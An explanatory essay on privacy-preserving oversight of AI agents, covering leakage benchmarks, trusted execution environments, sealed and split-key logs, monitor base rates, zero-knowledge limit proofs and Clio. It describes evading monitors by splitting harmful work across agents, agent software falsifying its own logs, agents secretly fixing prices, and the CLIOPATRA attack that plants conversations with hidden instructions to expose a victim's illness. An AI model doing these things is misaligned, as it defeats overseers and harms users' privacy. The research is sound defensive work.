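Scheduling a meeting is harder because some times are more inconvenient than others. Computer scientists treat this as distributed constraint optimisation, in which each agent knows its own restrictions and costs, and the agents exchange messages to find the choice with the lowest total cost. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, tested older protocols of this kind on tasks in which five agents had to fit five meetings into private calendars of 16 slots. Their leakage score measures how far other agents' beliefs about each slot move away from an even guess. These are the results when some appointments were costlier to move than others:

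| What agents disclose | Meetings booked | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Their cost for every slot | 100% | 12.40 |
| Scores for a broad set of slots | 99.1% | 23.55 |
| Only replies to proposed slots | 63.1% | 0.08 |
| Scores for a narrow set of slots | 48.9% | 0.00 |

The protocol that leaked no private data failed to book half of the meetings. But disclosing more data did not always lead to more bookings, since the second protocol leaked almost twice as much as the first and booked no more meetings.

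Agents running on seven language models booked between 77 and 84 per cent of the same meetings by chatting. Their leakage can't be compared directly with the protocols', because Zou and colleagues estimated it by asking the agents how their beliefs had changed. GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little, but it mentioned its own costs and constraints in only 6.3 per cent of cases, against 29.2 per cent for the others. It also had the most uneven division of inconvenience, probably because its partners didn't know how inconvenient their requests were. Low leakage doesn't have to make the division unfair, though, since Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the most even division.

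### What agents tell one another unprompted

None of the agents in the calendar tests revealed the private reason a slot was taken, but agents in other tests have leaked far more private information. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams with a coordinator and workers on 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each task came with private facts that the agents did not need to pass on. The agents' messages to one another contained such facts in 68.8 per cent of runs, while their final outputs did so in 27.2 per cent. Checking only the final outputs would have missed leaks in about 42 per cent of runs.

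In one healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues examined, an agent sent a patient's entire medical record to another agent while preparing an appointment confirmation, though the confirmation itself leaked no private data.

The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may well leak less. The test also counts any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even between two agents of the same company. This standard is strict but reasonable for a fleet whose operator keeps every message.

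*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that agents in a chain can each stay within a privacy limit while the chain as a whole leaks substantial private information. For example, one agent might mention when someone is leaving, and the next might mention where they are going.

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, describes a system meant to protect private data without relying on the agents' discretion. Ordinary software surrounds the agent and encrypts whatever it retrieves, so that only people entitled to the data can read it. If a manager asks for Aron's salary and the agent fetches Aaron's by mistake, the manager receives the wrong record but has no key to decrypt it.

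If an answer draws on several records, only someone entitled to all of them can read it. This rule blocks indirect questions, such as a request for Alice's salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and for Bob's if not. Without it, someone allowed to see Alice's and Bob's salaries but not Charlie's could tell whether Charlie earns more than 100,000 by seeing whose salary came back.

Across 914 test scenarios, the agents did the task correctly about 84 per cent of the time, and the private data stayed private every time. Encryption protected the data regardless of the agents' judgement. In the 12 scenarios based on real data thefts, the agents got every task wrong, but the thief would still have received nothing readable.

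The protection covers only data that someone has already labelled private, and it doesn't stop people from inferring other information from the answers they are entitled to receive. Karthikeyan and colleagues suggest differential privacy to limit such inferences but consider it unsolved for conversations. Unlike a count, a sentence has no obvious place to add noise.

### Sealed processors for agents that talk

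Agents that negotiate in ordinary language need a model to read each message, and running a model under cryptography is very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token for a small model running under multiparty computation. At that speed, a reply of 100 tokens would take more than eight hours.

A trusted execution environment is much faster. It is a sealed part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read, and it can prove which code it is running. Before A's agent discloses anything, it sends the processor a random number. The processor signs that number and a fingerprint of the program it is running, using a secret key stored in the hardware. The signature shows that the chip is genuine, the fingerprint identifies the program, and the random number shows that nobody is replaying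 an old answer. Engineers call this attestation. A's agent can then send its data, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read it.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable model confined in this way could act as a trusted third party. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a use for this arrangement. An inventor who explains an idea to an investor risks having it taken without payment, but an investor won't pay for an idea without hearing it. If their agents negotiate inside the sealed environment, the inventor's agent can explain the idea in full. Only a final agreement comes out, and if there is none, the program deletes the conversation. A's agent could likewise tell E's agent about the hospital, and the two households would see only the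 terms of the swap.

Confidential computing hardware slows well-configured machines only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of 1 to 3 per cent on these machines and 30 to 40 per cent on badly configured ones. They work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they did not test whether the hardware keeps data private.

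Protecting the answers reduces performance much more. A model in a sealed processor can still reveal a secret in response to a cleverly worded prompt. When Duddu and He attacked three small models in sealed processors, private details appeared in 49 to 100 per cent of the answers. They then trained the models to resist and had another model check every answer and rewrite any that leaked. This cut leaks to between 0 and 5 per cent. An answer that took 2 or 3 seconds to write took another 8.6 seconds to check, plus 29.4 if it needed rewriting. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense also fell by up to 5.3 percentage points.

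The true leakage may be higher, because Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to judge whether the filtered answers still hinted at a secret. The judge could easily miss a hint that the filter had missed. Someone also had to list the secrets in advance.

The same system can compare lists by meaning, which ordinary set intersection can't. Two hospitals whose drug lists have no item in common could find that both prescribe blood thinners. The system scored only 0.64 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is a fully correct answer.

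An observer outside the sealed processor can also learn from its behaviour. A longer answer takes longer to write, which could reveal how many items two lists share, so Duddu and He make every answer the same length. When the system looked up only the relevant records in a database, an observer who saw which records it opened could pick out a relevant one 63 per cent of the time. Reading every record for every question cut this to 5 per cent, but even with only 80 records it added about 26 times the work of a normal search.

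### Trusting the chip maker

All of this depends on the manufacturer's hardware and keys. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both exploit how current chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeats.

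SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail attack can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's systems. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can run AI programs without protection while appearing to run them sealed. According to SC Media, neither company plans to issue a fix. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for better hardware as unrealistic as of 2026.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the operator, whom the seal is supposed to keep out. A server in the building's basement therefore offers the households weak protection against a determined manager. A machine at a large cloud company is safer if nobody there cares what a charging slot is worth to A. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD's server chips using software alone.

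Bogetoft and colleagues had already objected to relying on a single sealed machine when they wrote about the Danish auction. Even if nobody can break the seal, that machine holds all the data in readable form, and the parties have to agree on who installs it, updates it and backs it up. They suggested that each party in a multiparty computation use sealed hardware to protect its own server. An attacker would then have to break several seals in different places.

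Agents are also poor judges of whether they are in a sealed environment. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average score was 0.30 when the models were told in their instructions that there was no sealed environment and 0.45 when they were told there was one. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

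Individual models differed widely from the averages. After a successful attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as it did on the bare claim, while GPT-4o disclosed 71 per cent less. Bottazzi and Park used no real sealed processor, but the agents could not know that. An operator could therefore get many agents to disclose more just by telling them that they were safe. A better design would have ordinary software check the attestation and withhold the household's data from the agent until the check succeeds.

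A working seal also keeps out people with good reasons to look. If two charging companies' agents agreed on a minimum price behind the seal, only the companies would receive the agreement, and no investigator could read how the agents had reached it.

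## Detecting dangerous behaviour without reading everything

When two charging companies' agents fix a minimum price, each company's own log shows only an agent choosing a price within its limits. The agreement becomes visible when someone compares the two logs. An attacker can hide a harmful job in the same way by splitting it among many agents, as in the GTG-1002 operation. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, meaning that an organisation can watch its own agents closely and still miss a pattern they are part of.

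Pooling everyone's logs would reveal coordination that can't be seen in separate logs, but it would also let whoever held them watch everyone. For example, a record showing that two households have taken turns bidding low since the spring also shows which nights each didn't bid at all.

Some collusion leaves public traces that investigators can find without private records, but an attack split among 20 agents does not. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers after they adopted pricing software. The programs had no direct way to communicate. A regulator could spot such a rise from prices and costs, although it would still have to rule out innocent explanations.

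### Sealed logs

One compromise is for each party to keep its own encrypted log and open it only when someone has good reason to ask. The company running an agent encrypts each entry, links the entries in a hash chain and sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, say. The hash doesn't reveal what the entries contain, but it lets the auditor detect any later changes to them. If a customer disputes a booking, the company decrypts the relevant entries and the auditor checks them against the hash.

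*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log of this kind that lets the company disclose one event at a time. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes the chain from digests of the entries' contents, so the company can erase old contents and still prove that the chain is unbroken. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a related arrangement, in which the data used to detect misuse stay in cloud storage that the customer controls.

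Sealing a log with a hash chain reveals later changes to it, but not whether it was accurate when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the others. The hash chain passed every check. Even without interference, SWE-agent, a widely used program, left out some of the model's attempts to use tools in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in its logs indicated that anything was missing.

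Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better seals can't solve this problem. Suppose the log of A's agent lists three bookings, all within the rules. The log would look the same if the agent had also made a forbidden booking and left it out. Checking that log alone therefore can't prove that every booking was allowed, though an authentic record of a forbidden booking would prove that at least one wasn't.

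The remedy is a second record that the agent's operator doesn't write. When Dai and colleagues compared agents' logs with a ledger kept outside the agents' software, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 genuine logs. (A method with a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent would still pass 84 genuine logs about one time in 20.)

However, their ledger held everything that passed between the software and the model, so whoever kept it could read it all. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only what the check requires. A gateway could store the time of each booking and a cryptographic commitment to its details, and the company would reveal the details only in a dispute. *Mandato* (2026) uses such commitments to avoid storing personal data in bulk.

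Sealed logs help investigate a harm somebody has already noticed, but they do little to uncover a secret price agreement, because nobody has a reason to open them.

### Three keys out of five

Encryption protects the households from the building's manager only if the manager can't decrypt the log alone. The servers in the private charging auction split each answer into three shares, and all three were needed to recover it. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a more flexible method, in which any *k* of *n* holders can recover a secret.

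Suppose five bodies hold shares of the key to the building's log: the manager, the tenants' committee, the electricity company, a consumer ombudsman and a court. Any three can open it. Let the key be 42, although a real one would have nearly 80 digits. A computer picks two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*² (modulo 101).

The shares are the curve's values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 64, 96, 37, 89 and 50. The computer then deletes the key and the curve.

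Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can calculate the key, which is the curve's value at *x* = 0. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, which equals 42 modulo 101. Two holders learn nothing about the key by pooling their shares, because each of the 101 possible keys fits exactly one curve through their two points.

Anyone who reassembles the key can open everything it encrypts. Giving each record its own key is therefore safer, as is threshold decryption, in which each holder does part of the decryption of a single record without revealing their share of the key.

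Dividing the key stops a curious manager from looking up who was away last weekend. It doesn't detect misbehaviour by agents, supply entries that were never logged, or prevent someone who reads an opened record from copying it.

### When an alarm justifies opening a record

The key holders need a rule for when to agree to open a record. Opening one whenever an AI monitor raises an alarm works badly when harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 agent runs is harmful, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Among 10 million runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless runs, about 100 for every harmful one it catches.

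Harmful requests can be very rare in practice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 1 in 50,000 contained requests that broke the company's election rules.

Opening a record for every alarm would expose all those harmless runs, and the key holders would probably start approving requests without reading them.

A better monitor would help, but its false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, before even half its alarms were true. It may be easier to check fewer runs and choose them more carefully:

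| Share of checked runs that are harmful | True alarms per 10 million runs | False alarms per 10 million runs | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

A complaint or an unexplained loss might narrow the search to a group in which 1 run in 100 is harmful. Of the runs the same monitor flags in that group, 91 per cent would be harmful. This adds a statistical argument to the legal and moral ones for requiring a specific reason before opening a record. Under that requirement, however, harms nobody has complained about may go unnoticed.

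The holders can also respond to an alarm without opening the whole record. They could first have a different monitor recheck the run inside a sealed processor, then reveal only the suspicious action, and decrypt the person's name last.

### Proving that an agent kept to a limit

Some checks don't require anyone to open a record. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to 10,000 dollars on an order and spends 8,200. Its software publishes a commitment to the amount,

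*C* = *vG* + *rH*,

where *v* is the amount, *r* is a random number, and *G* and *H* are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. Nobody can work out *v* from *C*, and the agent can't later pretend that *v* was something else.

Anyone can subtract this commitment from the public limit to get a commitment to the unspent 1,800 dollars. The software then proves that the hidden remainder is a whole number that fits in 32 binary digits, without revealing the digits. An order for 11,000 dollars would leave −1,000, a negative number, which can't be written that way, so the software couldn't produce a valid proof.

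*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working system that proved a client's share order was within a limit. Each proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to check on an ordinary processor, so speed is no obstacle for simple limits like this one.

Because commitments can be added together, the method can also catch some harm split among agents. If a company divides a $50,000 purchase among ten agents, a checker can add up the ten commitments and demand a proof about the total. But the checker has to know that the ten agents belong together.

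A proof covers only the committed number, which may differ from the number in the real order. Gopalakrishna proposes tying the proof to a sealed processor that reads the amount directly from the company's system, but tested this only with a simulation of the hardware's attestation service. The agent must also have no other way to place orders. Limits can't prevent collusion, because two sellers can each prove that their price is below 20 euros after secretly agreeing to charge 19.

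Rules that require judgement are harder still. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for every check that depends on an outside judge or experiment. In one example, a company wants to prove that a secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test. To run the test independently, a business partner would need a sample of the molecule, which would reveal its structure.

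Such proofs become possible if the laboratory signs its results, but the laboratory then sees the molecule and everyone has to trust its signature. Similarly, a reviewer would have to read an agent's plan before signing a statement that it was harmless, but the agent could then prove that it had this approval without showing the plan to anyone else.

### One person behind many agents

An anonymous credential can stop D from entering the charging auction under four names without revealing who D is.

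A trusted body checks D's identity once and signs a secret number that stays on D's device, without seeing the number, so it can't recognise D later. When D's agent bids, it proves in zero knowledge that it has a signed number and attaches a tag computed from that number and the date. A second bid that night would carry the same tag, so the auction would reject it, but the next night's tag looks unrelated. The agent also attaches D's name, encrypted so that three of the five key holders can read it if the agent causes damage, and proves that the name matches the credential.

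*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) outlines a related proof that an agent's principal was entitled to make a particular request. The agent can give this proof without disclosing the private details behind the entitlement. The work is still a proof of concept.

Credentials of this kind would expose D's extra agents. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), companies often use networks of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. The credentials would hinder these networks too, but they would not detect someone who pays 100 other people for the use of their credentials.

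How long a tag lasts determines what else the operator can learn. If tags last a month, the operator can see two households taking turns to bid low, but also which nights each household is away. Changing tags every night hides both patterns, because nobody can then link one household's bids from night to night.

### Clio and its successors

Aggregate analysis searches everyone's activity but reports only on groups. Anthropic's Clio system does this for conversations with its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars.

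Clio found coordinated abuse by many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The abuse was invisible in single conversations, none of which broke the rules. Staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

However, Anthropic turned off some of Clio's privacy protections for this work. Its safety analyses keep small groups, skip the final privacy check and let a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. The discovery is therefore good evidence that aggregate analysis can detect coordinated abuse, but not that it can detect it with all the protections in place. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

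The full protections can fail too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of the system on their own machines. If the system discards groups with fewer than 50 conversations, an attacker can plant 49 that resemble the victim's and contain hidden instructions to mention the victim's illness. If the victim's conversation joins them, the group reaches 50, and the system publishes a description that names the illness.

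The researchers knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom, but they extracted the illness from up to 65 per cent of invented medical conversations, with almost no wrong answers. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use Clio (renamed "Anthropic Insights" that August) to study how people use Claude, as its *Enabling independent research* describes. Privacy auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations before a study.

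Google's Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025) does similar work with differential privacy. (Kairouz co-wrote both the Urania paper and the attack on Clio.) In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used it to study 2.1 million conversations about making and editing images. Nobody looked at the images or individual prompts, and the total *ε* was at most 0.04.

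At that setting, adding one conversation can make any result at most about 4 per cent more likely. This protects an ordinary user but also prevents the system from exposing a lone attacker. For *m* conversations the limit is a factor of *e*^(0.04*m*), which is 1.5 for ten conversations and 55 for 100. A campaign of ten conversations would be very hard to detect, but one of several hundred might stand out.

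### Dividing the watchers

Oversight can also be divided so that no single body sees everything. The company that runs the agents might monitor their reasoning, while an outside body sees only the times and destinations of their messages. If the company's monitor fails or its staff ignore an alarm, the outside body may still notice a burst of traffic.

Operators can warn each other without sharing their customers' records. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Two charging companies could similarly use private set intersection to find customers both had flagged.

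Requiring flags from both companies removes most false alarms if the companies' mistakes are independent, just as a second monitor does. But the companies need a shared tag to recognise the same customer, which makes customers less anonymous. The companies also miss anyone who divides a harmful job so carefully that neither raises an alarm.

*AI Identity* (2026) recommends that when one company's agent hands work to another's, both companies keep records that refer to the same handover, so that an outside auditor can compare them. Carefully reading only one company's log is a much less effective way to detect alterations. In tests by Dai and colleagues, one AI examiner detected 49 per cent of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine ones. Another detected 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent. Panels of three people detected 37 per cent.

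An auditor doesn't always need to see the agents' output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes proofs that only one named auditor can verify, which prevents a compromised agent from looking for a more lenient auditor. But the auditor can't use the proof to convince anyone else.

Proposals for monitoring AI hardware would also reveal some information while keeping the rest private. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much computing power a training run used without exposing the developer's secrets. A regulator could enforce a limit on computing power with that figure alone, just as a gateway could enforce a limit on bookings by counting them, but neither total would show what the work was for.

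O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless design could help governments increase surveillance. They also consider chips that run only with a valid licence, which would make it possible to shut developers out as well as check on them.

### Delay, mission creep and captured key holders

Opening a sealed record takes time, which may be short in an emergency. Suppose each of the five key holders has an 80 per cent chance of responding within an hour and a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt or under someone else's control, all independently. The number who must agree then affects both speed and safety:

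| Holders who must agree | Chance that enough respond within an hour | Chance that enough are corrupt or controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

Three of five is a reasonable compromise on these assumptions, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in even an hour. The best answer is to let the gateway pause an agent without reading its records, and let the key holders decide afterwards whether to open them. A might lose a night's charging to a mistaken pause, but the pause wouldn't expose the reason for A's trip. With the monitor in the base-rate example, though, the gateway would pause about 100 harmless runs for every harmful one.

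Mission creep is harder to prevent with cryptography, which controls how many key holders must agree to open a record but not why they agree. Holders who at first opened records only after break-ins might later open them over unpaid bills. The building could publish the number of openings and the reason for each, but stated reasons can explain little, like the vague ones police entered for searches of Flock's cameras. Destroying the keys to old records on a fixed schedule is more effective. If the building deleted each night's keys after 14 days, nobody could open June's bids in December for a new purpose.

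Dividing a key gives little protection against capture if the holders aren't independent. A government that can compel the court, the electricity company and the ombudsman can get all the shares it needs. Choosing holders in different countries makes this harder but may slow legitimate requests. The households might also never find out that the log was read, because three holders who secretly pool their shares can decrypt a copy without leaving a trace in the original.
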